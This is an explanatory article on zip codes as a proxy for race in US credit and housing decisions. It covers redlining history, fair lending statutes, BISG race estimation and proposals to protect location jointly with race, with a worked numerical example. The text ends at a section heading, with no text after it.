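# Protecting Residential Location Alongside Race in Credit and Housing Decisions

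## Zip codes, race and the law of credit and housing

In the United States, race is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which federal law forbids lenders and landlords to base decisions such as refusing a loan or a tenancy. The same law generally allows them to ask where an applicant lives and to act on the answer. Because Americans of different races often live in different neighborhoods, location can serve as a proxy for race, a permitted piece of information that is correlated with race and so can bring a good deal of information about it into a decision that never mentions it.

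Some researchers want the law to protect location as well as race. In *Position*, Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2024) argue that designers of automated decision systems treat location as a neutral technical detail, although it correlates with several protected attributes, including race and national origin. Choosing between their proposal and its rivals requires some knowledge of postal geography, housing history and two federal statutes.

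### Zip codes and census tracts

The US Postal Service introduced zip codes in 1963 to deliver mail, not to mark the boundaries of communities. According to the Census Bureau's *ZIP Code Tabulation Areas (ZCTAs)*, the service assigns ranges of codes to regional post offices, which assign them to delivery routes. A route is a set of streets, or sometimes a single building that receives a lot of mail. Strictly speaking, a zip code is therefore a collection of delivery points with no border, and one company or one group of post office boxes can have its own code. The Postal Service also changes codes whenever its operations require it, according to an archived Census Bureau page.

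Statistics "by zip code" rest on an approximation. The Census Bureau gives each census block, the smallest unit on its maps, the zip code that most addresses in the block use, then joins blocks that share a code into a zip code tabulation area. Some households are therefore in a tabulation area whose code differs from the one on their mail. A statement that a zip code is 80 percent Black usually describes the tabulation area.

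Census tracts, by contrast, are drawn for statistics. The Census Bureau's *Geography Program Glossary* defines a tract as a small, relatively permanent subdivision of a county, generally with 1,200 to 8,000 people and ideally with 4,000. Its boundaries are meant to last so that censuses can be compared. The Iowa Data Center's *Census Tracts* describes tracts as designed to be relatively homogeneous in population, economic status and living conditions. The Atlanta Regional Commission, a planning agency, points out that local experts helped draw the tracts, whereas zip codes were set from the top down.

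In 2020 the Census Bureau counted 84,414 tracts and 33,642 zip code tabulation areas in the United States. The population was about 331 million, so a tract averaged roughly 3,900 people and a tabulation area 9,900. A zip code can thus combine a mostly Black district and a mostly white one into a single average, so a finding about tracts may not hold for zip codes. Federal bank examiners work with tracts, but a card issuer or a landlord usually starts from the zip code because the applicant has written it on the form.

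### The applicant's address and the property's location

"Location" also has two meanings in these decisions, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

One meaning of "residential location" is where the applicant lives now. A credit card issuer has no claim on the applicant's house, so the address matters mainly as a predictor of repayment. Similarly, a landlord screening a prospective tenant already knows where the rental building is, so the applicant's present and past addresses can only be clues about the applicant.

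The other meaning of location is where the property is. A mortgage lender can sell the house if the borrower stops paying, so the lender has a direct interest in the price it would fetch, which depends on the surroundings. Appraisers estimate that price largely from recent sales nearby. The property's location therefore has a business justification that a cardholder's address lacks, but using it can still bring race into the decision. Saxena and colleagues cite Howell and Korver-Glenn's finding that a neighborhood's racial composition determined appraised values more strongly in 2015 than in 1980.

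An applicant's residence and the property's location are the same when an owner refinances the home they live in, but differ when a family buys a home elsewhere. A buyer can, at least in principle, look for a house in another tract, while a credit card applicant would have to move to change the location a lender considers.

### How race became tied to place

Racial covenants were clauses in property deeds that barred owners from selling or renting to Black people, and often to Jewish or Asian people too. Developers adopted them widely after the Supreme Court struck down racial zoning in 1917. In 1934 Congress created the Federal Housing Administration, which insured lenders against default on mortgages that met its standards. In its manual, the agency told underwriters to mark down neighborhoods where they expected Black residents to arrive, and recommended covenants as a safeguard. Insured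 loans had smaller down payments and longer repayment periods, so white families could buy homes in new suburbs on terms that few Black families could get. The courts stopped enforcing racial covenants in 1948, and Congress outlawed them in 1968.

Redlining means denying credit or services to an area, or offering them on worse terms, because of the race or national origin of its residents. The word recalls the maps of the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency that refinanced troubled mortgages during the Depression. In the second half of the 1930s, its staff graded neighborhoods in more than 200 cities and gave nearly all Black neighborhoods the lowest grade, which was colored red on the maps.

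Economists disagree about how much harm the maps did. Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps* (2021), compared places on either side of the old grade boundaries. They found that the lower-graded side went on to have more segregation, less homeownership and lower house values, and concluded that the maps caused part of the difference. Fishback, Rose and colleagues, in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (2024), doubt that the maps had so much effect. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation had made most of its loans before it drew them, and it had lent to Black borrowers in areas that it later colored red. The Federal Housing Administration, using its own methods, largely excluded Black borrowers and older central neighborhoods from the start. In this view, the maps mostly recorded segregation that private discrimination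 had already produced, and the insurance rules did more of the later damage. This seems to fit the order of events better, though the maps may still have had some effect at the boundaries. Neither side disputes that federal policy helped to link race to where people lived.

The link between race and residential location has since weakened, but it remains. A common measure of segregation is the dissimilarity index, the percentage of one group that would have to move to another tract for the two groups to be spread evenly across a metropolitan area. Logan and Stults, in *The Persistence of Segregation in the Metropolis* (2021), put the average for Black and white Americans at 55 in the 2020 census.

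### The two federal statutes

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers the sale, rental and financing of dwellings. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) lists the Act's protected attributes as race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers all types of credit, including business loans. Congress first aimed it at discrimination against women and later added other protections. The Act now prohibits discrimination based on race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, receipt of public assistance, and the exercise of rights under federal consumer credit law, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by the National Consumer Law Center, which advocates for borrowers.

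Location is on neither list. States can add attributes of their own, and a few have restricted geographic discrimination as such. The two federal acts overlap where someone borrows against a home:

| Decision | Location that chiefly matters | Federal statute |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card or ordinary personal loan | Applicant's current address | Equal Credit Opportunity Act |
| Rental application | Applicant's current and past addresses | Fair Housing Act |
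| Mortgage to buy a home | Location of the property | Both |
| Refinancing or home equity loan on one's own home | The two are the same | Both |
| Appraisal for a mortgage | Location of the property | Both |

The law also affects whether anyone can detect racial disparities in lending. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids creditors to ask about an applicant's race. Mortgages are the main exception. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) traces this exception to the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, which Congress passed in response to redlining and which requires many lenders to record and report applicants' race. Other creditors may collect such data to test their own lending for discrimination, but few do, possibly because they fear it could be used against them in court. A credit card issuer may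 therefore use zip codes for years without knowing whether it rejects some racial groups more often than others.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. The first, disparate treatment, means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, including through a proxy chosen for that purpose. A landlord commits it by turning away Black applicants, or by turning away everyone from a certain zip code in order to exclude Black applicants.

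Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a neutral rule, whatever the intent. Suppose that a lender refuses all applicants from zip codes where past borrowers often defaulted, and that Black applicants live in those zip codes more often than white applicants do. A claim against the lender goes through three steps, which Kumar and colleagues set out:

1. The plaintiff points to a specific policy and shows that it harms a protected group disproportionately.
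2. The lender may answer that the policy serves a legitimate business need.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing a less discriminatory alternative, another rule or model that serves the same need with a smaller gap between groups, which the lender declined to use.

The first step requires statistics. Courts in employment cases compare selection rates, and as a rule of thumb, a ratio below 80 percent suggests adverse impact. If a lender approves 60 percent of white applicants and 42 percent of Black applicants, the ratio is 42/60, or 70 percent, which supports a claim against the lender. But raw approval rates seldom settle a credit case, because courts generally expect a comparison of *qualified* applicants. If the lender approves 80 percent of creditworthy white applicants and 76 percent of creditworthy Black applicants, the ratio rises to 95 percent and the claim looks weak. The result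 depends heavily on who counts as qualified, and on whether the measure of qualification itself reflects where people live.

The business necessity defense is also a serious obstacle. As of 2022, Kumar and colleagues knew of no successful disparate-impact challenge to credit scores, partly because regulators had interpreted business necessity generously and partly because lenders could credibly argue that scores gave minority borrowers more access to credit than older methods did. A lender who can show that zip codes predict default would make a similar defense.

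The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The case, *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, was about location. A nonprofit objected that Texas was steering tax credits for low-income housing toward Black inner-city areas and away from white suburbs. The Court relied on the wording and purpose of the Act, on its earlier readings of similar statutes, and on the fact that Congress had amended the Act without overriding the unanimous view of the federal appeals courts. It also held that a statistical gap alone is not enough, and that the plaintiff has to show that the challenged policy caused the gap.

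HUD's disparate-impact rule has changed with administrations. HUD issued the rule in 2013, replaced it in 2020 with a version that a federal court blocked before it took effect, and restored the original in 2023. In January 2026 it proposed deleting the rule and leaving the matter to the courts, and in a later notice it still described this as a proposal. Deletion would not undo the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling, because an agency cannot repeal the Court's reading of a statute. However, Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* warns that deletion may narrow one of the few remaining ways to challenge structural barriers to housing.

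Disparate-impact claims have a weaker legal basis in credit outside housing. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, and in 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the doctrine from Regulation B, its rule implementing the Act.

### What the law already forbids

Existing law already prohibits lenders from avoiding an area because of its residents' race, whatever the applicant's own race. In *Laufman v. Oakley Building & Loan Company* (1976), a federal court in Ohio allowed a white couple to sue over a refused mortgage on a house in a racially mixed neighborhood. For credit other than mortgages, NCLC notes that borrowers can still challenge redlining under older federal civil rights statutes, which require proof of intent, and under state law. The law also covers reverse redlining, in which a lender targets a minority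 area for loans on unusually bad terms. Plaintiffs can prove the targeting by showing where the lender opened branches and advertised.

The case is harder when a lender avoids the same area and cites default rates as the reason. A disparate treatment claim fails without evidence of a racial motive, and a disparate impact claim, where the statute allows one, must overcome the defense of business necessity. There are four competing positions on how the law should treat such a lender, or a landlord who reasons the same way.

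Supporters of joint protection would make race and location a joint protected attribute, so that neither could change the decision for otherwise similar applicants. At a minimum, they would treat an address as immutable, meaning that a person cannot change it or cannot fairly be required to, where discrimination by location is documented. Others would forbid lenders and landlords to use location at all, while some would let them use it to assess risk if they removed its racial effect. The narrowest rule would prohibit only the deliberate use of location as a proxy for race.

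## How a zip code stands in for race in a decision

A lender that refuses everyone from a mostly Black zip code could have arrived at that rule in three ways, and the applicant gets the same rejection letter in each case. The lender may have wanted to keep Black applicants out. In its statistical model, the zip code may have picked up the effects of facts the lender never collected. Or lending there may really be riskier, whoever the borrower is.

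### Deliberate exclusion, absorption and local risk

When a lender or landlord deliberately uses a zip code to exclude applicants by race, the zip code is useful only because of who lives there. This is disparate treatment, and even the narrowest of the four positions would forbid it.

A zip code can stand in for race even when the lender has no bad motive. Suppose that borrowers with wealthier parents default less often, because somebody can cover a missed payment, and that the application form does not ask about parents. White families have more wealth than Black families on average, and the two groups tend to live in different places. Now the lender fits a blind model, one without race as an input, to its past loans. Those loans will include more defaults in mostly Black zip codes, so the model will give the zip code a heavy weight, even if nothing about the place itself makes anybody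 default. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions* (Sandy, Chance and colleagues, 2025) quotes legal scholars who use the term "redundant encodings" for cases where one variable predicts both the outcome that the lender legitimately cares about and membership in a protected group. The people most at risk are members of the protected group who would have repaid.

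A zip code can predict default because of local risk. A plant may close and unemployment rise across the area, or house prices may fall until owners owe more than their homes are worth. If most residents are Black, a lender that reduces lending there will refuse Black applicants more often, but the zip code would predict default just as well if the residents were white.

The distinction affects what counts as proxy discrimination. Sandy and colleagues quote a definition by law professors Prince and Schwarcz, under which a neutral practice qualifies only if it is useful to the decision-maker at least partly *because* it harms the protected group. Deliberate exclusion clearly meets this definition, and absorption arguably does too, since part of the zip code's predictive value comes from its correlation with race. Local risk does not meet it, but a disparate impact claim can start from harm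 by any of the three routes.

Even showing the harm can be difficult. In *Cherry v. Amoco Oil Co.* (1980), a federal court in Georgia considered an oil company's credit scoring model that rated Atlanta zip codes. The plaintiff's plot of the low-rated zip codes showed that acceptance rates fell as the percentage of residents who were not white rose. The court held that this did not establish even a preliminary case. Sandy and colleagues cite the decision when explaining why an analyst should check whether credit applicants resemble the residents of their zip code.

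### A worked example: North and South

A hypothetical example helps distinguish absorption from local risk. Two zip codes, North and South, each have 1,000 loan applicants. Group A makes up 80 percent of applicants in North and 20 percent in South, and the rest are in group B.

| Zip code | Group A | Group B | Blind model's prediction for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 800 applicants, 4% default | 200 applicants, 8% default | 4.8% |
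| South | 200 applicants, 6% default | 800 applicants, 10% default | 9.2% |

The blind model has only the zip code, so its best prediction is the average default rate in each place. In North, 32 defaults from group A and 16 from group B make 48 in 1,000, or 4.8 percent. In South, 12 from group A and 80 from group B make 92 in 1,000, or 9.2 percent. The model therefore predicts a default risk 4.4 percentage points higher for a South address than for a North one.

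But moving from North to South raises the default rate by only 2 points within either group. That is the effect of location. The other 2.4 points come from race-linked differences. Within each zip code, members of group B default 4 points more often than members of group A, for reasons such as family wealth that the model has no data on, and group B's share of applicants is 60 percentage points higher in South:

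4.4 = 2 + (4 × 0.6)

So more than half of the penalty on a South address is absorption.

A lender cannot tell from its default records alone whether a zip code predicts default because of local risk or because it stands in for race. Suppose North is 80 percent group A and South is 80 percent group B, and location has no effect, so that group A defaults at 4 percent and group B at 8 percent in both places. The model would still predict 4.8 percent for North and 7.2 percent for South, and the lender could truthfully report that South applicants default more. Now suppose instead that both groups default at 4 percent in North and 6 percent in South. The lender would again see more defaults in South, this time entirely because of local risk. Telling these cases apart requires data on race or on the facts missing from the model. Any defense that rests only on the zip code's power to predict default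 has this weakness.

With the original figures, a lender that approves anyone with a predicted risk below 7.5 percent would approve everyone in North and nobody in South. It would therefore approve 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. Group B's approval rate would be 25 percent of group A's, far below the 80 percent rule of thumb.

The harm only partly follows race. An A applicant in South has a 6 percent risk and is refused, while a B applicant in North has an 8 percent risk and gets a loan. The model overstates the first applicant's risk by 3.2 points and understates the second's by the same amount. For B applicants in South, who receive most of the refusals, the model predicts 9.2 percent, slightly below the group's true rate of 10 percent.

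That last figure is an average, so it doesn't show some of the people whom absorption hurts most. If family wealth explains the whole 4-point difference, a B applicant in South whose parents are as well off as a typical A family also has a 6 percent risk. The lender refuses that person because the neighbors are short of money. Correcting the scores and dropping the zip code are both possible responses, but they have different results.

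In the example, a zip code is also only a partial substitute for race. Across both places, the true default rate is 9.6 percent for group B and 4.4 percent for group A, a difference of 5.2 points. The blind model's average predictions are 8.3 percent for group B and 5.7 percent for group A, a difference of about 2.6 points, roughly half the true one. The model overestimates group A's overall risk and underestimates group B's.

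Something similar happens in at least one real lender's data. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 79,000 personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019 using a blind model. If a lender prices risk accurately, loans to different groups should earn similar returns. Loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3 and 8.8 percent a year, while loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7 percent. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers trained a blind model on the same inputs and traced part of the shortfall to underestimates of Black borrowers' risk. A blind model therefore does not always recover race in full and then overcharge for it. The audit offers little evidence about zip codes in particular, and even an accurate average for a group would not protect a creditworthy member of it.

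Car insurance quotes can differ by race almost entirely because of where people live. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, collected average quotes for a single imaginary driver, with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord, in the 100 North Carolina zip codes with the most voters. They then gave each registered voter the quote for that voter's zip code, age group and sex. Black voters' quotes averaged about $2.65 a month more than white voters'. Adjusting for age, sex and each zip code's income, poverty and unemployment reduced the difference to about $1.74. These amounts are small, and without figures on accidents and claims in each zip code, nobody can say how much of the difference reflects local risk.

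### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Regulators use the same correlation to check lenders' decisions for discrimination. An examiner who wants to know whether a car lender charges Black borrowers more first has to estimate which borrowers are Black. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Elliott and colleagues developed for health care research. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes the version the bureau used to examine lenders. Lenders may not use such estimates to make their decisions.

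BISG starts from the surname and then updates on the address:

P(race given surname and area) is proportional to P(race given surname) × P(area given race)

The first term comes from a Census Bureau list of 151,671 surnames, which covers about 90 percent of the population and gives the racial breakdown of each name. The second term is the share of a racial group's whole population that lives in the area, rather than the group's share of the area's residents. The analyst multiplies the two terms for each race, then divides each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to 100 percent.

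Adding an address to a surname can turn a weak clue about group membership into a fairly strong one. In the North and South example, suppose 30 percent of applicants with a given surname belong to group B and the rest to group A. Overall, 80 percent of B applicants and 20 percent of A applicants live in South. For a South address, multiplying the surname and address shares gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for group B and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for group A, so the probability of B is 0.24 / 0.38, or 63 percent. With a North address, the probability for the same surname is about 10 percent.

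Multiplying the terms assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, but relatives who share a surname often live near one another. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) addresses this by adding state voter file data on where surnames occur. It also finds that standard BISG is relatively inaccurate for small groups.

### How accurate the estimates are

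The CFPB tested BISG by comparing its estimates with the race reported by 190,435 mortgage applicants in 2011 and 2012. It also tested surname and location separately, which shows how much each contributes. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates matched reported race perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they were useless.

| Estimate uses | Black | White | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
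|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname only | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Location only | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Both (BISG) | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Surnames alone identify Hispanic and Asian applicants almost as well as surnames and location together, with location adding 0.03 or less. For Black applicants, location adds 0.30 and is by itself a better guide than the surname. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, attribute the weakness of surnames as a guide for Black applicants largely to the legacy of slavery, which left Black and white Americans with many of the same names. Of the ten most common surnames among Black Americans, Jackson is the only one held mostly by Black people, at 53 percent.

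The location-only figures bear most directly on the proxy problem, since a lender's model would normally have the address but not the surname. The CFPB also reports how often a randomly chosen Black applicant gets a higher estimated probability of being Black than a randomly chosen applicant who is not Black. This happens 90 percent of the time with location alone and 95 percent with BISG, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These figures probably overstate slightly how well zip codes predict race, because the CFPB used census block groups, which are smaller than tracts, wherever it could place an address exactly. The loss in accuracy from using zip codes may be modest, since according to *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022), matching people to zip codes achieves most of the improvement that geography can offer, although matching them to blocks works best.

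BISG can rank applicants well by their probability of being Black and still fail to identify many Black applicants. In the CFPB's data, 5,210 applicants had an estimated probability of at least 80 percent, and 89 percent of them had reported being Black. But that group included only 39 percent of the Black applicants in the sample. Another 12 percent of Black applicants had estimates below 10 percent, so BISG would have classified them, with some confidence, as not Black. BISG also overestimated the total number of Black applicants by about a fifth, because it relies on census figures for all adult residents and mortgage applicants are disproportionately white.

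Other tests gave similar results. Zhang (2018), in *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies*, also compared the methods on mortgage data and found that BISG predicted reported race better than surname or location alone. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) reduced the estimates to a yes-or-no label for minority status and found a correlation of 0.57 between that label and what mortgage applicants reported. Xin and colleagues used data on 1.85 million North Carolina voters to test a version that adds first names. It labeled 81 percent of all voters correctly but only 65 percent of Black voters, and it labeled most of the other Black voters white.

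BISG's results look considerably worse for small businesses. Greenwald and colleagues used loans from the Paycheck Protection Program, the federal relief scheme of 2020 and 2021, in which some owners reported their race. Among owners who were Black or whom BISG labeled Black, 26 percent were Black and correctly labeled, 28 percent were Black but missed, and 46 percent were not Black. The study assigned labels by a weighted lottery, which inflates the errors: an owner with a 20 percent probability of being Black had a 20 percent chance of being labeled Black. It also covered only owners with a traceable LinkedIn profile. BISG tended to miss Black owners who lived in richer, whiter zip codes or had postgraduate degrees, and to mislabel other owners who lived in zip codes with many Black residents.

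### How the errors distort a measured gap

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) recount in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that the CFPB used BISG estimates in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans. The industry attacked the method, and in 2015 FI Showroom's *CFPB Officials Acknowledge Issues With Proxy Methodology, American Banker Reports* described internal documents in which officials conceded that the method might overestimate disparities.

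*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) shows that the measured gap between groups depends on how the analyst uses the probabilities of group membership. One option is to count everyone whose probability is above a threshold, say 50 percent, as a member of the group. In North and South, with location as the only clue, this labels all of North as A and all of South as B. The lender approved everyone in North and nobody in South, so the measured gap is 100 percentage points, although the true gap is 60. The threshold counts approved B applicants as A and refused A applicants as B, and both mistakes widen the measured gap.

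The alternative is to use the probabilities as weights, so that each North applicant counts as 0.8 of an A and 0.2 of a B. This gives the correct approval rates, 80 percent for A and 20 percent for B, because the lender's decision depended only on the zip code. Suppose instead that a loan officer approves 90 percent of A applicants and 50 percent of B applicants in North, and still refuses everyone in South. The true gap is then 62 points, 72 percent against 10. But weighting applies North's overall approval rate of 82 percent to both groups, so it misses discrimination within a zip code and measures a gap of only 49 points.

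Chen and colleagues used only the census tract to estimate race in about 17 million mortgage applications. Assigning applicants a race when its estimated probability passed a threshold overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. Among Black applicants, a high threshold selects those in heavily Black tracts, where lenders approved them less often than elsewhere. Weighting each applicant by the probability of each race understated the gaps. This suggests that lenders also treated applicants within the same tract differently by race, although differences in income or credit history could produce the same pattern.

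This helps explain why estimates in two studies were off in opposite directions. In applications to an online marketplace for small-business loans, Greenwald and colleagues measured an approval gap of 1.3 points using BISG labels and 2.3 points using race judged from photographs. The BISG labels were drawn at random according to each applicant's probabilities, which on average is like weighting by those probabilities, so an underestimate is expected. Xin and colleagues instead labeled each voter with their most probable race, and the difference in insurance quotes rose from $2.65 with reported race to $3.42. Mislabeling alone would have shrunk the difference to $1.71 by mixing the groups. But the people labeled Black lived disproportionately in zip codes with many Black residents, where quotes were higher for reasons that reported race did not capture.

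Better estimates of race would not fully solve the problem. Kallus and colleagues describe the problem as combining two sets of records that nobody can match person by person. The lender's file holds addresses and decisions, while the census holds addresses and race. Together they usually determine only a range of possible gaps. In the version with the biased loan officer, the file shows 820 approvals and 180 refusals in North. If all the refusals went to group A, the gap is 42 points, and if they all went to group B, it is 78. Both figures are consistent with the records.

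When the zip code alone determines the decision, the range shrinks to a single number, 60 points in the original example. An auditor can therefore measure the racial effect of such a rule without learning any applicant's race, if the applicants resemble the residents of their area. The more a lender's decisions vary among people at similar addresses, the less the auditor can conclude from surnames and maps.

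## The case for protecting location together with race

The lender in the North and South example never used race, yet it approved 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. One response is to protect location along with race. Saxena and colleagues first posted this proposal in 2024 and have since revised it as a position paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They write mainly for the computer scientists who build lending and pricing models, so they put a rule for designing systems ahead of an argument for changing the law.

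Saxena and colleagues would apply joint protection in fields with a documented history of discrimination by location. Under joint protection, neither race nor location may change the decision for otherwise similar applicants. Where this is impractical, they would treat an address as immutable instead. They do not specify how much evidence a documented history requires, or who decides what is impractical. Mortgage lending presumably qualifies because of redlining, but credit cards are a less obvious case.

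The stronger version relies on individual fairness, the requirement that people who are alike in relevant respects receive similar decisions. Dwork and colleagues gave it a mathematical form in 2012, which Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, write as follows:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ L × d(x, y)

Here M(x) is the decision for applicant x, d measures how different two applicants are, D measures how different their decisions are, and the constant L limits how fast decisions may change as applicants become less alike. Under joint protection, d leaves out race and location. Two applicants with the same income, debts and payment history are then at distance zero, and the formula requires identical decisions even if one lives in North and the other in South. The formula does not require equal approval rates across groups, so approval rates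 can still differ by race if incomes do.

### Why race alone is not enough

Saxena and colleagues' first reason is that location is correlated with several protected attributes. Immigrants often live near one another, so an address can indicate national origin. It can also indicate that a tenant pays with a housing voucher, and some states forbid landlords to discriminate by source of income. They also list gender, though its correlation with home address seems weak, since men and women mostly live in the same neighborhoods. A lender that corrected its use of zip codes only for race could still penalize people from immigrant areas.

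The second reason to protect location together with race is that location looks neutral. A design team that would never add a column for race may add one for zip code without discussing it. Similarly, choosing a delivery area looks like a logistics problem that can be solved without thinking about race. Yet a 2016 Bloomberg investigation found that Amazon's same-day delivery disproportionately left out minority neighborhoods in a way that income differences alone could not explain.

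A good income does not reliably spare a Black family the penalty for living in a disadvantaged neighborhood. Saxena and colleagues cite the sociologist Patrick Sharkey's finding that Black families earning at least $100,000 tend to live in neighborhoods as disadvantaged as those of the average white family earning $30,000 or less. A lender that scores neighborhoods would therefore tend to score a Black applicant lower than a white applicant with the same salary.

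The authors argue that protecting location without race would not work either. Several earlier definitions of "spatial fairness" are based only on whether outcomes differ between places, and American law does not generally forbid such differences. Such a test can also miss racial discrimination. Suppose the lender approves 200 people in North and 200 in South, all from group A. Its approval rate is 20 percent in both places, so it passes the test even though it has refused every applicant from group B.

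### What "joint" could mean

The phrase "joint protected attribute" can mean at least three things, and they lead to very different lending decisions in North and South.

Taken most literally, protecting location together with race means that the lender ignores both. The zip code was the only thing it knew about its 2,000 applicants, so without it they all look the same. Because 140 of them would default, the model gives everyone a 7 percent risk. With a cut-off of 7.5 percent, the lender approves everyone, including 1,000 South applicants, who default at a rate of 9.2 percent. With a cut-off of 6.5 percent, it refuses everyone, including the North applicants, who default at a rate of only 4.8 percent. The racial gap is zero in both cases.

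For most lenders, ignoring both attributes amounts to a ban on location, limited to fields with a documented history of discrimination.

Alternatively, the lender could treat each combination of race and place as a separate cell and equalize outcomes across all of them. The example has four cells, one for each group in each place. If the lender still made 1,000 loans, it would approve half of each cell and could expect 16 + 8 + 6 + 40 = 70 defaults, compared with 48 when it lends only in North. It would also have to know each applicant's race, which Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about except for mortgages. If it set a different cut-off for each racial group to equalize approval rates, it could face a disparate treatment claim. With real zip codes there would be tens of thousands of cells, many of them nearly empty.

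A narrower interpretation protects location only where it tracks race. Saxena and colleagues' wording partly supports this, since they would protect location together with the attributes "it perpetuates bias against." Of the 4.4 points the blind model adds for a South address, 2.4 come from race-linked differences and 2 from the place itself. Removing the 2.4 points leaves scores of 6 percent in North and 8 percent in South, the rates each place would have if half its applicants came from each group.

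| Interpretation | Score in North | Score in South | Approved at a 7.5% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current blind model | 4.8% | 9.2% | Everyone in North, nobody in South |
| Ignore race and location | 7% | 7% | Everyone |
| Equalize every race-and-place cell | No single score | No single score | The same share of each cell |
| Protect location only where it tracks race | 6% | 8% | Everyone in North, nobody in South |

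The narrow interpretation removes more than half of the penalty on South but changes no decisions. If the cut-off were 8.5 percent, it would get every South applicant a loan. Someone who judges such a reform by the scores could easily overestimate what it had achieved.

The position paper's central sentence best fits the first interpretation, because it requires similar decisions "regardless of their race and location." But the same researchers' 2025 follow-up, the *Legally-Compliant Spatial Fairness Framework*, seems closer to the narrow interpretation. According to *B-Fair* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026), the framework helps separate outcomes that merely depend on where people live from outcomes that specifically affect legally protected groups.

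*Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same method. An auditor looks for pairs of areas whose residents are alike in unprotected traits but differ in a protected one, then tests whether the two areas' outcomes differ substantially. If North and South had similar incomes and unemployment, the auditor would compare them and find approval rates of 100 percent in North and zero in South. If a plant closure had just raised unemployment in South, the areas would no longer match, and the lender could keep refusing South applicants without any objection from the auditor.

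Much therefore depends on the traits used to judge whether two areas are alike. Lettich and colleagues point out that choosing these traits may take deep knowledge of the task. They add that someone could hide a disparity by redrawing the map to merge a badly treated area with a well-treated neighbor.

### The relevant information in an address

In their paper's introduction, Saxena and colleagues reject an earlier suggestion that designers should drop protected attributes and all their proxies from the data, because a proxy can carry other information that a lender may legitimately want, such as crime rates associated with zip codes in mortgage underwriting. This objection is in tension with their own definition, which requires similar decisions regardless of location and so prevents the crime rate that location reveals from affecting the decision.

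One possible reply is that the crime rate is an unprotected fact in its own right. Two buyers with equal incomes would then not be alike if their houses were in areas with different crime rates, and the lender could treat them differently. But North and South each have a single crime rate, so a lender that replaced the zip code with the local crime rate would get exactly the same predictions as before, 4.8 and 9.2 percent. With thousands of zip codes the substitution is less exact, but a few local statistics, such as crime, unemployment and recent house prices, would identify many areas fairly well. Joint protection could therefore change nothing if lenders may use enough local facts.

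A better approach is to protect location in some decisions but not others. Jafta and colleagues consider it legitimate to use location in pricing flood insurance, since a house in a desert clearly should not cost the same to insure as one in a very rainy area. They consider it illegitimate to lower a credit score because the applicant lives in a poor neighborhood. On this view, a card issuer would have to ignore the applicant's address, but a mortgage lender could still consider what the house would sell for.

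Saxena and colleagues would protect location and race jointly where discrimination by location is documented. This is sensible, but it creates a problem for their proposal because the best-documented case is mortgage lending, where location also has its strongest business justification.

Jafta and colleagues argue that auditors cannot determine from data which differences between places are legitimate. In any one city, harmless regional variation will partly coincide by chance with where a minority lives, and an auditor cannot tell that part from discrimination. They want regulators to declare in advance which applicants count as comparable and how much variation between places a fair system may show. Otherwise, the auditor could adjust these choices to reach any verdict.

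Researchers tested their approach on simulated cities of 800 people, where they knew which systems were fair. An audit that allowed no legitimate variation between places wrongly flagged 15.9 percent of the fair systems, when it should have flagged about 5 percent. A regulator that adopted the literal version of joint protection would apply roughly this no-variation standard. Audits that allowed some variation and were calibrated to each city wrongly flagged between 3.4 and 6.2 percent of fair systems, but the version an auditor could use in practice caught only 22.4 percent of the unfair ones.

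The measure behind these audits, *B-Fair*, departs further from ordinary lending practice than the position paper does. It removes the effect of location from applicants' other characteristics before comparing them. Someone who earns $44,000 where $40,000 is typical would count as similar to someone who earns $64,000 where $60,000 is typical, because each earns $4,000 more than is typical for their area. The measure then gives more weight to pairs whose areas differ more in racial composition, and none to pairs whose areas have the same composition.

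This method addresses the effect that location has on a decision through income. But a lender will reasonably object that the second applicant has $20,000 more a year to repay the loan. The method may be more useful for detecting inherited disadvantage than for deciding how much to lend.

### Treating an address as immutable

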